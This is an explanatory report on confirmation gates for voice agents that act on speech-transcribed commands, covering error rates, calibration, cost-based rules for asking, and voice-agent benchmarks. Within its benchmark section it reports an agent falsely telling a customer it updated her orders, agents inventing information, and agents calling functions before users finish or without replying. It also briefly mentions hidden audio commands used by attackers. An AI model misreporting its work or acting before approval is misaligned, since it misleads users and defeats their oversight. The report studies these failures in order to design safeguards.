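# Human confirmation as a safeguard for actions taken on speech-transcribed commands

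## From spoken words to an executed action

Human confirmation is a safeguard for software that acts on spoken commands. The software converts speech to text, interprets the command, and presents its interpretation to a person, who can approve or stop the action before any money moves or any record changes. Designers add this step because speech recognisers make mistakes, and one wrong word can change the whole action. However, confirmation takes time, and people miss some of the errors they are there to catch.

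Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, point out that spoken dialogue systems have long used a speech recogniser's confidence to decide whether to accept, confirm or reject a request. Those systems served one user at a time, in turns, and the user could correct a misheard value in the next turn. Voice agents, meaning systems that take speech and act through other software, now make payments, send messages and control devices, often with effects that are hard to undo. Latif and colleagues argue that these agents have largely dropped the older confirmation methods just as the consequences of a wrong action have become more serious.

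Take a simple case. A user tells a phone to "pay the plumber fifteen pounds", and the system hears "fifty".

### The path of one command

The phone's microphone records audio. Software decides whether the recording contains speech, filters out the phone's own playback, and estimates when the speaker has finished. A speech recogniser then converts the audio into a transcript, which here reads "pay the plumber fifty pounds". The system interprets the transcript by identifying the operation (a payment) and filling in the details, matching "the plumber" to an entry in the user's contacts and setting the amount to 50. It then builds a proposed action, usually a structured function call that names the operation, the payee's account and the sum. The bank's software receives that call and executes it by moving the money.

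Only the recogniser made an error here. Every later stage worked properly on the wrong number, and there was no reason to stop because fifty pounds is an ordinary plumber's bill and, if anything, more believable than fifteen.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, call the critical point on this path the commitment boundary. Before it, an interpretation is provisional and the system can easily drop it. After it, the system has written the interpretation into lasting state, built a plan on it, or turned it into a request that is ready to run. Answering a question before the boundary takes the user a few seconds, while a mistake discovered afterward may require a cancellation or a refund. Xu and colleagues also separate several later events that a single "success" label tends to merge. The system can choose a function without running it, run it without changing the account, or change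 the account without giving the user what they wanted, as happened with the plumber's payment.

### Word error rate, confidence and calibration

Word error rate (w) is the usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy. Count the words the recogniser substituted (S), dropped (D) and inserted (I), and divide by the number of words the person actually spoke (N):

w = (S + D + I) / N

The plumber command has five words, so the counts are easy to do by hand.

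| Transcript | Errors | w | Likely payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay the plumber fifty pounds | 1 substituted | 1/5 = 20% | £50 |
| pay plumber fifteen pounds | 1 dropped | 1/5 = 20% | £15 |
| hey pay the plumber fifteen pound | 1 inserted, 1 substituted | 2/5 = 40% | £15 |

The transcript with the highest word error rate still results in a payment of the right amount. Xu and colleagues note that word error rate gives every word the same weight, although a wrong name or number can change the operation even when every other word is correct. They add that published rates depend heavily on the subject matter, accents and noise in the test recordings.

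Word error rate also requires a reference transcript of what the person said. A live system has no such transcript, so it relies on a confidence score, which is its own estimate, usually between 0 and 1, of how likely it is to have a word or command right. Many systems compute this score with a small add-on model that uses features of the recogniser's output. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, instead retrained Whisper, a widely used recogniser, to take the audio and a finished transcript and return a score for each word. The smallest version of Whisper roughly matched a strong add-on model on recordings like those in its training data and beat it on eight other datasets. The large version beat the add-on model on all of them.

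A system might give "plumber" a confidence score of 0.97 and "fifty" a score of 0.55, and its designer would want it to ask the user about "fifty". How far the designer can rely on these scores depends on their calibration, which is how closely they match the share of words that are correct. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) describes the standard test, which sorts words into bins by score and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin. Suppose 200 words score about 0.9. If 180 of them are correct, the scores in that bin are well calibrated. If only 150 are correct, accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of words in each bin, and maximum calibration error is the largest gap.

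Good calibration does not guarantee a useful score. A recogniser that gives every word 0.95 and gets 95% of words right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not show which words are wrong. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), calibrating one recogniser's scores reduced its overconfidence but also narrowed the gap between the scores of right and wrong words. Scores also differed greatly between two recognisers and varied with the speaker's emotion and the length of the utterance, so a cut-off of 0.8 that suits one product may be quite wrong for another.

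### Cascades and models that take audio directly

The path described above is a cascade, in which a recogniser writes the transcript and a language model works from it. The alternative is a single model that takes the audio and produces the answer or the function call, and need not write a transcript first. A team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology built both for one competition. In the cascade described in *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026), the team replaced the audio in the language model's input with the recogniser's text. A hesitation before the number, or a second voice in the room, could therefore affect the model's output only if the recogniser had put it into the text.

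The evidence is mixed on whether models that take audio directly make fewer errors like "fifty" for "fifteen". In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026), a direct model answered spoken questions better than a cascade built on a closely matched language model. Its share of exactly right answers was 5.5 percentage points higher, averaged over seven levels of noise. The comparison covers only one direct model, and the paper calls the result preliminary. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), by contrast, cascades did better than direct models in background noise. One direct model, Ultravox, behaved almost identically to its matched cascade, while a second behaved quite differently. The two papers tested different models, so neither refutes the other, but together they give a designer little reason to skip confirmation just because a product takes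 audio directly.

The choice of design more clearly affects what a checker can inspect. A cascade can expose the recording, the transcript with its scores, the interpretation and the proposed call. Someone who compares the recording with the transcript will see that the recogniser produced "fifty". A direct model may leave only the recording and the call. Xu and colleagues mention a partial exception, Moshi, which generates an internal stream of text alongside its audio. A checker could use that text to see part of how the model got from speech to action, but not all of it.

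An operator may run a separate recogniser to keep a written record of what a direct model received, but the model does not act on that record, so the log might show "fifteen" beside a payment of fifty. Even when a transcript and an agent's reply agree, the agreement may be false. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, warns that a recogniser can turn different spoken sounds into identical text, and therefore does not penalise an agent for reading back a code, date or amount that already looks right in the transcript. In either design, a person can check the proposed action, and can answer "£50 to the plumber?" without seeing a transcript.

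### Where a person can check

At a confirmation gate, the system holds an action until a person approves it. The gate fits most naturally just before execution, when the action is complete enough to describe and can still be cancelled without consequences. Latif and colleagues put their decision step there, so the model may go on talking while the system holds any function call until that step clears it.

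In self-confirmation, the speaker checks the system's understanding of their own command. The speaker can recognize a misheard amount because they remember saying "fifteen", or at least know what they owe. But they may not see details that the confirmation question leaves out, such as which of two plumbers in the contact list the system has picked.

In third-party review, someone other than the speaker checks the transcript or the proposed action. Suppose a customer says "pay the plumber fifteen pounds" and the system transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty". A clerk sees the transcript next to a proposed payment of £50 and approves it because the two match. To catch the error, the clerk needs evidence from outside the transcript, such as the recording, an invoice for £15, or a call with the customer. Without such evidence, a reviewer can still spot an absurd amount or a breach of company rules,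 possibly better than the speaker can, but cannot distinguish a plausible mishearing from a correct command.

Correcting an error afterwards depends on someone noticing it. A user who sees that a plumber was paid £35 too much can ask for the money back, which works if the plumber is honest and the bank has a procedure for returning it. Later correction doesn't help when an action has immediate physical effects.

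A confirmation gate also has to block any action that has not been approved. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), the developers' report on a voice model, distinguishes behaviour that a model has learned from permissions that the surrounding software enforces. A model trained to ask before paying will usually ask, but a payment service that rejects any call without a recorded approval will block the payment even when the model fails to ask.

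### Confirmation, authentication and authorisation

Confirmation establishes whether the system has understood what the speaker meant, authentication establishes who is speaking, and authorisation establishes whether that person may have this action carried out. Suppose a teenager says "pay the plumber fifteen pounds" to a parent's phone. The recogniser transcribes every word correctly, the teenager confirms the command, and voice matching correctly identifies a member of the household. The payment is still improper if the parent never gave the teenager use of the account. Xu and colleagues likewise treat a recognised voice as evidence of who spoke, and permission to act as a separate question.

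Latif and colleagues give this a simple mathematical form. An action is right only if the speech was addressed to the system (probability α), came from someone entitled to ask (σ), and reached the system with its content intact (γ). The probability p that all of this holds cannot exceed the smallest of the three values. If the conditions are independent given the audio, p is their product:

p = α × σ × γ

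If each probability is 0.95, p is about 0.86. The transcription can therefore be 95% likely to be correct while the action has about a one in seven chance of being unwanted. Whether 0.86 is high enough to act without asking depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much a question would inconvenience the user. The estimate of σ is also generous, since it comes from voice matching and assumes that the enrolled user is allowed to request any of the actions considered.

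Even a perfectly transcribed command may not have been meant for the system, or may come from someone who has no right to give it. Latif and colleagues give the examples of a television that says "order more milk" and a guest who says "unlock the door". Asking for confirmation prevents the unwanted milk order if the system treats silence as refusal, but it does not stop the guest, who will say yes.

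An agent can also act before the user has finished speaking. A user says "pay the plumber fifty, sorry, fifteen pounds", and the agent sends the payment after "fifty". Agents start early to respond faster. Xu and colleagues cite a system that predicted the end of a speaker's turn up to 2.56 seconds ahead and cut the average response delay by about half a second. Starting early is harmless while the system can still discard the work. Once a call is pending, the correction has to reach that call, because it isn't cancelled when the agent stops talking. Attackers can also hide commands in audio that people nearby do not notice. Tests of current agents suggest that failures of these kinds are common, even without an attacker.

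### Current uses

In medicine, spoken words already become records on a large scale. An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* cites expert estimates that a third of providers have access to one. At WashU (2026), the physician can review the draft, check the transcript and make edits before adding the note to the patient's record. The physician spoke half of the conversation and heard the rest, and so falls between the two types of checker. WashU's own chief medical officer for its physicians' practice describes the notes as "very accurate". Rhode Island now requires a review of the note, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*.

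Payment companies in India are adding speech to the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the country's instant payment network. Computer Weekly's *Why voice is becoming India's next payment frontier* describes commands such as "Send 500 rupees to Rahul". Nearly all the article's claims, about both benefits and risks, come from firms that sell payment or security products. One of them, Sophos, warns that criminals can replay a recorded command or clone a voice from seconds of audio, which makes a spoken "yes" weak proof of identity. A typed PIN adds a separate check. India TV's *BHIM introduces MyUPI* reports that users of MyUPI, a conversational assistant in the BHIM payments app, must enter their PIN again to repeat an earlier payment. The PIN will not catch a misheard amount unless the user also reads the amount. In customer service, Xu and colleagues describe Yuma, a vendor whose voice agent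 identifies a caller, obtains spoken confirmation and then changes an address or issues a refund. They stress that this is the vendor's own account, not an independent evaluation of how accurately the agent checks permission.

In February 2026, the driver of a Lynk & Co Z20 on a Chinese highway at night asked the car to turn off its reading lights, and the headlights went out. The driver repeatedly asked for the headlights to be turned back on, but the system replied that it could not complete the operation, and the car hit a guardrail, according to CarNewsChina's *Car crashes after voice command kills headlights* (2026). A company executive confirmed the fault. Press accounts do not settle whether the recogniser or the interpretation failed, but Ismail's *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (2026) includes a clue from owners who tried other electric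 cars. Most of those cars blocked a direct request to switch off the headlights, but some models accepted a vague request about "all lights". Lynk & Co's remedy went further than a confirmation question, since drivers can now switch off the headlights of a moving car only by hand, according to the executive's statement in Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving*.

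## How transcription errors become wrong actions

A recogniser with a word error rate of 5% gets about 19 words in 20 right. The share of commands with an error is much larger than 5%, because a command often depends on several words all being right.

### From word errors to command errors

Suppose the recogniser gets each word wrong with probability w, and an error on one word makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely. It gets a given word right with probability 1 − w, and all n words of a command right with probability (1 − w)^n. The command error rate (e), the share of commands whose transcript contains at least one error, is the remainder:

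e = 1 − (1 − w)^n

| w | e, 5 words | e, 10 words | e, 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

If word errors are independent, about 40% of ten-word commands contain at least one error at a word error rate of 5%. At a rate of 1%, about 10% still do.

Real errors tend to cluster, though. Noise from a passing lorry can garble five words of one command and none of the next. If a recogniser gets 50 of the 1,000 words wrong in 100 ten-word commands, independent errors would spoil about 40 commands, but errors that fall five to a command would spoil only ten. In this example, e could be anything from 5% (five commands wrong in every word) to 50% (one error in each of 50 commands), so it can't be calculated from a published word error rate alone.

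How much errors cluster depends on the recordings. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 recogniser set-ups on 300 recordings of people dictating workplace messages. Each recording held about five values that software would need exactly, such as an amount, a date or an account number. The best recogniser recovered 91.8% of the values and got every value right in 68.7% of recordings, close to the roughly 66% that the formula predicts if errors are independent. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) had voice agents phone simulated callers to collect missing details. When agents had to collect three details, they got all three right in 53% of calls, against 46% predicted by a formula of the same kind.

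The formula also counts harmless errors, such as dropping "the" from "pay the plumber". If only one error in five changed the action, the share of ten-word commands with an action-changing error would fall from 40% to about 10%. Designers can't assume a fraction like that, because the risk is concentrated in a few words. Dropping "don't" from "don't pay the plumber" leaves a fluent command with the opposite meaning.

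Names, addresses and codes are also harder to recognise than ordinary words. Across the set-ups that Baumgartner and colleagues tested, recognisers recovered 93.7% of numbers, amounts, dates and measurements, but 87.3% of identifiers such as account numbers and product codes. The median recogniser recovered 63.1% of e-mail addresses and 55% of postal addresses. Ray and Barres found a similar ranking. Agents captured 60% of dates correctly under all three sound conditions, but only 30% of people's names and 2% of medication names.

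Choosing a recogniser by word error rate can therefore mean choosing one that is worse at recovering values. In Baumgartner and colleagues' comparison, the system with the lowest word error rate, 4.3%, ranked twelfth of 19 at recovering values and got every value right in half of the recordings. A system with a rate of 5.9% got every value right in more than two-thirds. The rank correlation between word error rate and value recovery was −0.28, where −1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly. The strength of this result depends on the scoring. An earlier version of the paper covered 12 set-ups and found a correlation of −0.73. It used an ordinary word error rate, which can penalise digits where the reference spells numbers out.

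### Current accuracy, and whom recognisers mishear

The lowest published error rates come from clean, read speech. In *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), two strong recognisers had error rates of about 38% on Nepali-accented English, compared with the 2–3% their developers reported on audiobook recordings. Noise is unlikely to explain much of the increase, since only three of the 57 participants were in noisy surroundings. In *Sada-ASR* (2026), several leading systems had error rates of 23–25% on six public Arabic test sets, which include both clean and noisy speech. Laskar, Fu and colleagues tested the effect of noise alone in *From Text to Voice* (2026) by mixing recordings of cafés, traffic and meeting rooms into synthetic speech and transcribing it with Whisper. The error rate rose but stayed below 10%.

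The last column below applies the formula to each rate. It is a rough guide, and likely to be too high where errors cluster.

| Speech | Source | w | e for ten words, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read English, clean | *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* | 2–3% | 18–26% |
| Synthetic English, clean | Laskar and colleagues | 3.4–4.9% | 29–40% |
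| Synthetic English, background noise | Laskar and colleagues | 4.2–8.2% | 35–57% |
| Careful workplace dictation, 18 of 19 set-ups | Baumgartner and colleagues | 4.3–10.3% | 36–66% |
| Arabic, six public test sets | *Sada-ASR* | 23–25% | 93–94% |
| Nepali-accented English | *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* | about 38% | 99% |

Synthetic speech is probably an easy test, even with noise, because real callers hesitate, talk over the agent and change their minds. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) comes closer to real calls, with 129 hours of unscripted, role-played customer calls in 14 English accents. Error rates varied widely between accents, even for recognisers with good averages. They also depended on how the software split the long recordings, and most systems did best when people split them by hand.

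Different systems do worst with different speakers. Ray and Barres tested three systems with five synthetic caller voices, and each system's success rate on ordinary calls was 15 to 28 percentage points higher with its best voice than with its worst. Two systems did best with a voice called Mildred and the third with one called Wei. All three checked more often when words were hard or unfamiliar, but none checked more often with the voice it understood worst. Ray and Barres warn against reading these results as differences between groups of people. A single synthetic voice cannot represent everyone with an accent, and after statistical correction only one system showed clear evidence that success varied across the five voices.

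An average error rate can therefore badly understate how often some users will need a confirmation gate. A bank that tunes its confirmation questions on speakers with a 3% word error rate may let through a large share of the wrong payments from customers whose rate is ten times higher.

### Repair, or a plausible wrong action

A language model decides how to act on the recogniser's transcript, and it may correct errors in it. If the transcript reads "pay the plumper fifteen pounds" and the user has one plumber among their contacts, the model can work out the payee because the context rules out "plumper". If the recogniser writes "fifty" instead of "fifteen", the sentence still makes sense, so the model passes the error on. The model can also do harm by tidying the transcript, for example by turning a garbled e-mail address into a well-formed one that belongs to someone else and looks more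 trustworthy than the original.

Laskar and colleagues measured how much speech adds to the errors models already make on written requests. They converted the requests in two existing written tests of function calling into speech, using three synthesisers with two voices each. They kept the available functions and correct answers unchanged, so each model faced the same requests in writing and in speech. One test has 313 requests that need a function call. The other has 300 requests for which the model must decide whether to call a function at all. Two experts listened to 300 clips and judged that 97.7% of the clean ones and 94.3% of the noisy ones kept the original content.

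On the first test, moving from text to speech cost three leading models between 1.8 and 4.8 points out of 100. Sending the audio through a separate recogniser first made little difference either way. The authors then examined the requests that a model had handled correctly in writing and got wrong in speech, and sorted them into four classes:

- **Decision**: the model makes the wrong choice about using a function, for example by replying in words when it should have made a payment.
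- **Tool selection**: it calls the wrong function, such as a balance check instead of a payment.
- **Argument schema**: it picks the right function but omits a required detail or adds an invalid one, for example by leaving out the payee.
- **Argument value**: it fills in the right fields with wrong content, such as £50 for £15.

| Model | Score, text → speech | Decision | Tool selection | Argument schema | Argument value |
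|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live (Google) | 73.0 → 70.4 | 25.8% | 11.8% | 5.2% | 57.2% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 (OpenAI) | 64.0 → 59.2 | 37.4% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni (open model) | 62.2 → 60.4 | 30.4% | 15.5% | 14.6% | 39.5% |

Wrong values are the largest class of error for every model, and the class that a confirmation question can best reveal. Decision errors are the second largest. They suggest that speech can change a model's judgement about whether to act, a problem that better word recognition may not fix.

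The average score dropped only slightly, but many individual results changed. Gemini failed in speech 229 times on requests that it had got right in writing, which is about one in eight spoken trials if every request ran in all six voices. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, because such models can answer the same request differently on a second attempt. Vague wording also lowered scores more than speech did. Qwen3-Omni lost 24.6 points when the requests were rewritten to be vague and given as text, many times what it had lost to speech.

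On the second test, the models often called a function when the request did not require one. Qwen3-Omni recognised 92.7% of the spoken requests that required a function, but only 43.9% of those that did not. GPT-Realtime-1.5 was more balanced, at 85.2% and 73.1%.

### Whole conversations: τ-Voice

The drop of two to five points, which seems tolerable, was measured on single requests in clear synthetic speech. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested whole customer-service calls, using 278 retail, airline and telecoms tasks such as returning an item or changing a flight. A simulated caller talks to the agent, and software then compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one, so a single wrong address fails the task.

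GPT-5, working in text, completed 85% of the tasks. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31–51% with clean audio and American accents, and 26–38% in realistic conditions with varied accents, background noise, lost audio and interruptions. The OpenAI and xAI agents had most of their shortfall from the text result even with clean audio, and the Google agent had nearly all of it.

The researchers added the difficulties one at a time on the retail tasks. On average, accents lowered scores by 10 percentage points, interruptions and other turn-taking behaviour by 7, and noise by 4. The effects again varied widely between agents. Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent from 48% to 30%, but Google's only from 45% to 44%. The researchers call these figures indicative because the accents were synthetic. They also expect speech impediments to cause trouble, but did not test them.

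Ray and colleagues attribute 79–90% of the failures they examined to "agent behavior", meaning that the agent, rather than the simulated caller, made the first critical mistake. They checked this because a badly behaved caller would have made the benchmark unfair. The figure therefore does not show that mishearing hardly matters. Two people labelled 91 failed calls. Of these, 43 involved tasks that text models could do but most voice agents could not, even with clean audio. The other 48 involved tasks that most voice agents could do with clean audio but not in realistic conditions.

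| First critical mistake | Failed even with clean audio (43 calls) | Failed only in realistic conditions (48 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: reasoning or wrong step | 13 | 16 |
| Agent: transcription | 10 | 16 |
| Agent: invented information | 6 | 6 |
| Agent: unresponsive or out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated caller | 9 | 5 |

Transcription errors are therefore part of "agent behavior" and account for 26 of the 91 calls. This count may understate their effect, since agents often failed to take down names and email addresses that callers had spelled out letter by letter. The caller then could not pass the identity check, which blocked every later step. However, the calls were chosen because of where they failed, so the shares do not describe failures in general.

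These results are going out of date quickly. On Sierra's *τ-voice* leaderboard, the best voice agent's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, while the best text agents scored about 85%. Sierra credits the latest jump to a voice model that reasons before it acts. However, *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 still passed less than half of Audio MultiChallenge, a test of longer spoken conversations, although it clearly beat its predecessor.

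### When speakers correct themselves

Callers also change a command while they are giving it. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 recordings of 12 real people, made mostly with built-in microphones. The agents had to call simulated functions for travel, finance, housing and shopping, and 21 of the scenarios included a self-correction.

GPT-Realtime did best, handling 58.8% of the self-corrections properly. Gemini Live 2.5 handled 47.1%, Gemini Live 3.1 and Ultravox 35.3% each, Grok 29.4%, and a cascade of Whisper and a text model 17.6%. With so few scenarios, one more success raises a score by about six points, so the order of the middle systems means little. The gap between GPT-Realtime and the cascade is less likely to be due to chance.

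In one scenario, a traveller changes the destination from Rome to Milan and the date from 1 June to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome 2.27 seconds before the speaker had finished. The cascade also searched for Rome, because Whisper had finalised the transcript before the correction arrived and the language model never received the word "Milan". GPT-Realtime got both changes right.

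Acting early was common. Grok called a function before the speaker had finished in 41.6% of cases, and even GPT-Realtime did so in 10.8%.

### What a check of the transcript can expose

A transcript check works best when the recogniser made the error and the speaker does the checking. Someone who said "Milan" and sees only "Rome" will probably notice. A reviewer who isn't the speaker, like the clerk in the plumber example, needs the recording or other outside evidence. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) points out that transcription also discards tone of voice before a cascade makes any decision, so someone who reads "Oh great, cancel everything" may mistake a joke for an instruction.

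Reading only the transcript gives false reassurance when the transcript is right but the action is wrong. In one of Lin and colleagues' scenarios, the user asked to "convert a thousand dollars to euros" and Ultravox prepared a conversion to Nigerian naira. A transcript of the request would not show this error, but either the speaker or a reviewer can catch it by looking at the proposed call. The reviewer may do as well as the speaker here because the call visibly contradicts the request.

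Some failures never reach a person who could check them. In 22 of Lin and colleagues' 100 scenarios, Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken reply, but it still called functions in 86% of those. Unless separate software holds the function call, a person can only review it afterward.

An agent may also leave a step out. The agents in τ-Voice's retail tasks had instructions to list the details of any change and obtain a "yes" before making it. In one call, a customer wanted to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct her address on two orders and in her profile. The agent asked whether she would like a 500-piece puzzle instead, and she said yes, but it never made the exchange. It changed the address in her profile and wrongly told her that it had also updated the orders. Her "yes" did not help, because a confirmation question gives the customer a chance to stop a wrong action but does not ensure that the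 agent carries out the right one. Finding the three missing changes requires comparing the final records with her requests.

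## When asking is worth the cost

If a bank asked its customers to confirm every spoken payment, most of the questions would waste their time because most payments would already be right. If it never asked, it would send £50 instead of £15 whenever the recogniser transcribed "fifteen" as "fifty". Latif and colleagues propose a rule for deciding whether asking is worthwhile for each command.

### The cost rule

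The rule needs four quantities:

- **p** is the probability that the proposed action is what an authorised user intended.
- **G** is the gain from carrying out the right action.
- **C** is the cost of carrying out a wrong one, which is higher when the action is harder to reverse.
- **k** is the effort that answering a question costs the user.

G, C and k must be in the same unit, such as pounds or minutes.

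If the system acts immediately, it gains G with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so acting is worth pG − (1 − p)C on average. If it asks first, the rule assumes that the answer removes all doubt. The user then gets the right action and pays only the effort of answering, so asking is worth G − k. Acting is at least as good as asking when

pG − (1 − p)C ≥ G − k

which rearranges to

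(1 − p)(G + C) ≤ k

The left side is the expected loss from not asking. With probability 1 − p the user misses the gain and also suffers the cost of the wrong action. If that expected loss is smaller than the effort of a question, the system should go ahead. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p ≥ 1 − k/(G + C)

Latif and colleagues set G = 1 and k = 0.3. An action with C = 1 then needs p of at least 0.85, and an action with C = 10 needs about 0.97.

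For the plumber payment, suppose that paying by voice is worth £1 to the customer and that answering a question takes 30p worth of their time. If they can cancel a wrong payment with one tap, C is perhaps £1 and the threshold is 0.85. If they have to phone the plumber and then the bank, C might be £10 and the threshold 0.97. If the plumber also refuses to return the extra £35, C is £45 and the threshold rises to 0.993. These figures are invented, but they show that the same transcript can justify acting at one bank and asking at another.

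### Why transcript confidence is not p

Transcript confidence covers only the words, whereas p also depends on the speaker and the addressee.

Suppose the recogniser gives the plumber command a well-calibrated score of 0.98. The system also estimates a probability of 0.99 that the customer was talking to it and 0.98 that the voice belongs to someone entitled to pay. If the three are independent, p is about 0.95. At C = 10, the threshold for acting without asking is 0.97, so the system should ask. If it used the transcript score instead of p, it would send the payment without asking. In the earlier example, where all three probabilities were 0.95 and p was about 0.86, the system should act without asking only if C is no higher than about 1.1.

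Latif and colleagues give the example of a parcel order in which a bystander's voice overlaps the house number. The system's confidence is 0.9 that the user is addressing it and 0.85 that the voice is the account holder's, but only 0.55 in the number. The product is about 0.42, far below the 0.97 required for a paid, hard-to-reverse order, so the system asks the user whether the number is fifteen or fifty.

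Asking is pointless if the voice came from a television. Let α again be the probability that the speech was meant for the system, and let M be the loss from ignoring a genuine request. Asking has an expected value of αG − k and staying silent has one of −αM, so asking is better only if α is greater than k/(G + M). With M = 0.5 and the other values as before, this threshold is 0.2. Latif and colleagues expect designers to set a higher threshold, because a device that questions bystanders annoys people in ways k does not include.

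### From Chow's rule to dialogue managers

The idea of asking a person only about doubtful cases is older than voice agents. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces classifiers that can decline to answer to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, and one with a reject option can pass the doubtful inputs to a human expert, who then spends time on only a small share of the cases.

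*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's rule for a yes-or-no question. Let c be the penalty for declining to answer as a fraction of the penalty for an error. The classifier answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers "no" if it is below c, and declines in between. With c = 0.2, it answers only when it is more than 80% sure. Latif and colleagues adapt this rule by replacing the refusal with a question. In their version, c is k/(G + C), where k is the effort of a question and G + C is the loss that it can prevent.

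In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied the same reasoning to an office assistant called LookOut. LookOut read the user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. The expected value of each option is a straight line when plotted against that probability. The option with the highest expected value changes at two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting.

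*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2013, originally from 2000) extended the approach to spoken conversation. The paper's system compared the expected value of several responses, including carrying out the request, confirming a guess and asking the user to repeat. In one demonstration, where the system controlled a slide presentation, the recogniser transcribed "Next slide please" as "Next slide Luiz". The speaker was facing the camera and the likely request was clear, so the system changed the slide without asking. When the speaker turned to the audience, the system could treat the speech as meant for someone else.

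The best reply also changed as a conversation went on. After the user's first correction, confirming the system's next guess had the highest expected value. The user kept rejecting its guesses, and after the third turn troubleshooting had a higher expected value than confirmation. Repeating a question that has already failed is therefore worth less than asking it the first time, which a fixed k does not capture.

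*Planning and Acting under Uncertainty* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2013) used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing a series of actions when the true situation is hidden. Its example was a tour guide to the Forbidden City in Beijing. The hidden situation combined what the visitor wanted, such as the height of a gate, with the condition of the system, such as noise or overheard speech, giving 40 combinations. The guide kept a probability for each combination and updated them all after every utterance, so two muffled requests for the gate could together make the probability of that request fairly high. The designers assigned a reward to a right answer and penalties to a wrong answer and to each question.

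A POMDP can plan several turns ahead, whereas Latif and colleagues' rule compares one action with one question. However, Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, call exact versions of POMDPs computationally intractable. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, reports that the approach proved its benefits on toy systems but that recognition errors are "impossible to detect reliably". The simpler rule avoids the heavy computation but has the same problem with undetected errors.

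### When the checker misses errors

A customer may say "yes" to "£50 to the plumber?" without noticing the amount. The cost rule assumes this never happens. Latif and colleagues do not derive a threshold for this case, so the derivation below is original to this report.

Let d be the detection rate, the share of wrong actions shown to a checker that the checker catches. Suppose that someone then corrects every error caught, and that the checker never stops a right action. Asking is worth

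pG + (1 − p)[dG − (1 − d)C] − k

The term in square brackets covers the wrong actions. A share d of them end in the right action and gain G, and the rest go ahead and cost C. Compared with acting immediately, the question adds d(1 − p)(G + C) and costs k. The system should therefore act without asking when

p ≥ 1 − k/(d(G + C))

When the detection rate d is 1, this is the original rule. The table gives thresholds for other detection rates, again with G = 1 and k = 0.3.

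| Detection rate (d) | Threshold, C = 1 | Threshold, C = 10 | Threshold, C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.994 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.985 |

The threshold falls as the checker gets worse, because a question that catches fewer errors is less often worth the effort. As a result, more harm gets through. Suppose there are 1,000 payments, each with p = 0.96 and C = 10, of which about 40 will be wrong. With a perfect checker, the system should ask about all of them, which takes 300 units of effort and stops all 40 errors. With a checker who catches half the errors, the threshold is just under 0.95, so the system should send all 1,000 payments without asking. The 40 errors then cause a loss of 440 units, counting the lost gains. Asking would stop 20 of them, but the other 20 would cause a loss of 220 units and the questions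 would take another 300, for a total of 520.

A low threshold may therefore mean only that the available check is poor, not that the action is safe. The derivation also overestimates the checker, since a real one will sometimes stop a correct payment and may become less attentive after repeated questions, which would lower d further.

The speaker and a third-party reviewer will usually have different values of d and k. The clerk in the plumber example, who sees only the transcript, has a detection rate near zero for the misheard amount. At C = 10, if d is below about 0.03, the clerk's check is worth less than 0.3 units of effort at any value of p. Letting the clerk play the recording would raise d, but it would also raise k, because listening takes time.

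Latif and colleagues do treat a different failure, in which the user leaves or answers too vaguely and the system then does nothing. If a question succeeds with probability q, the threshold is

1 − ((1 − q)(G + M) + k)/(G + C)

With q = 0.8, M = 0.5 and C = 10, this is about 0.95, the same as for a checker who misses half the errors. The consequences differ, though, because a customer who walks away delays paying the plumber, while one who misses the error lets £50 leave the account.

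### Making mistakes cheaper

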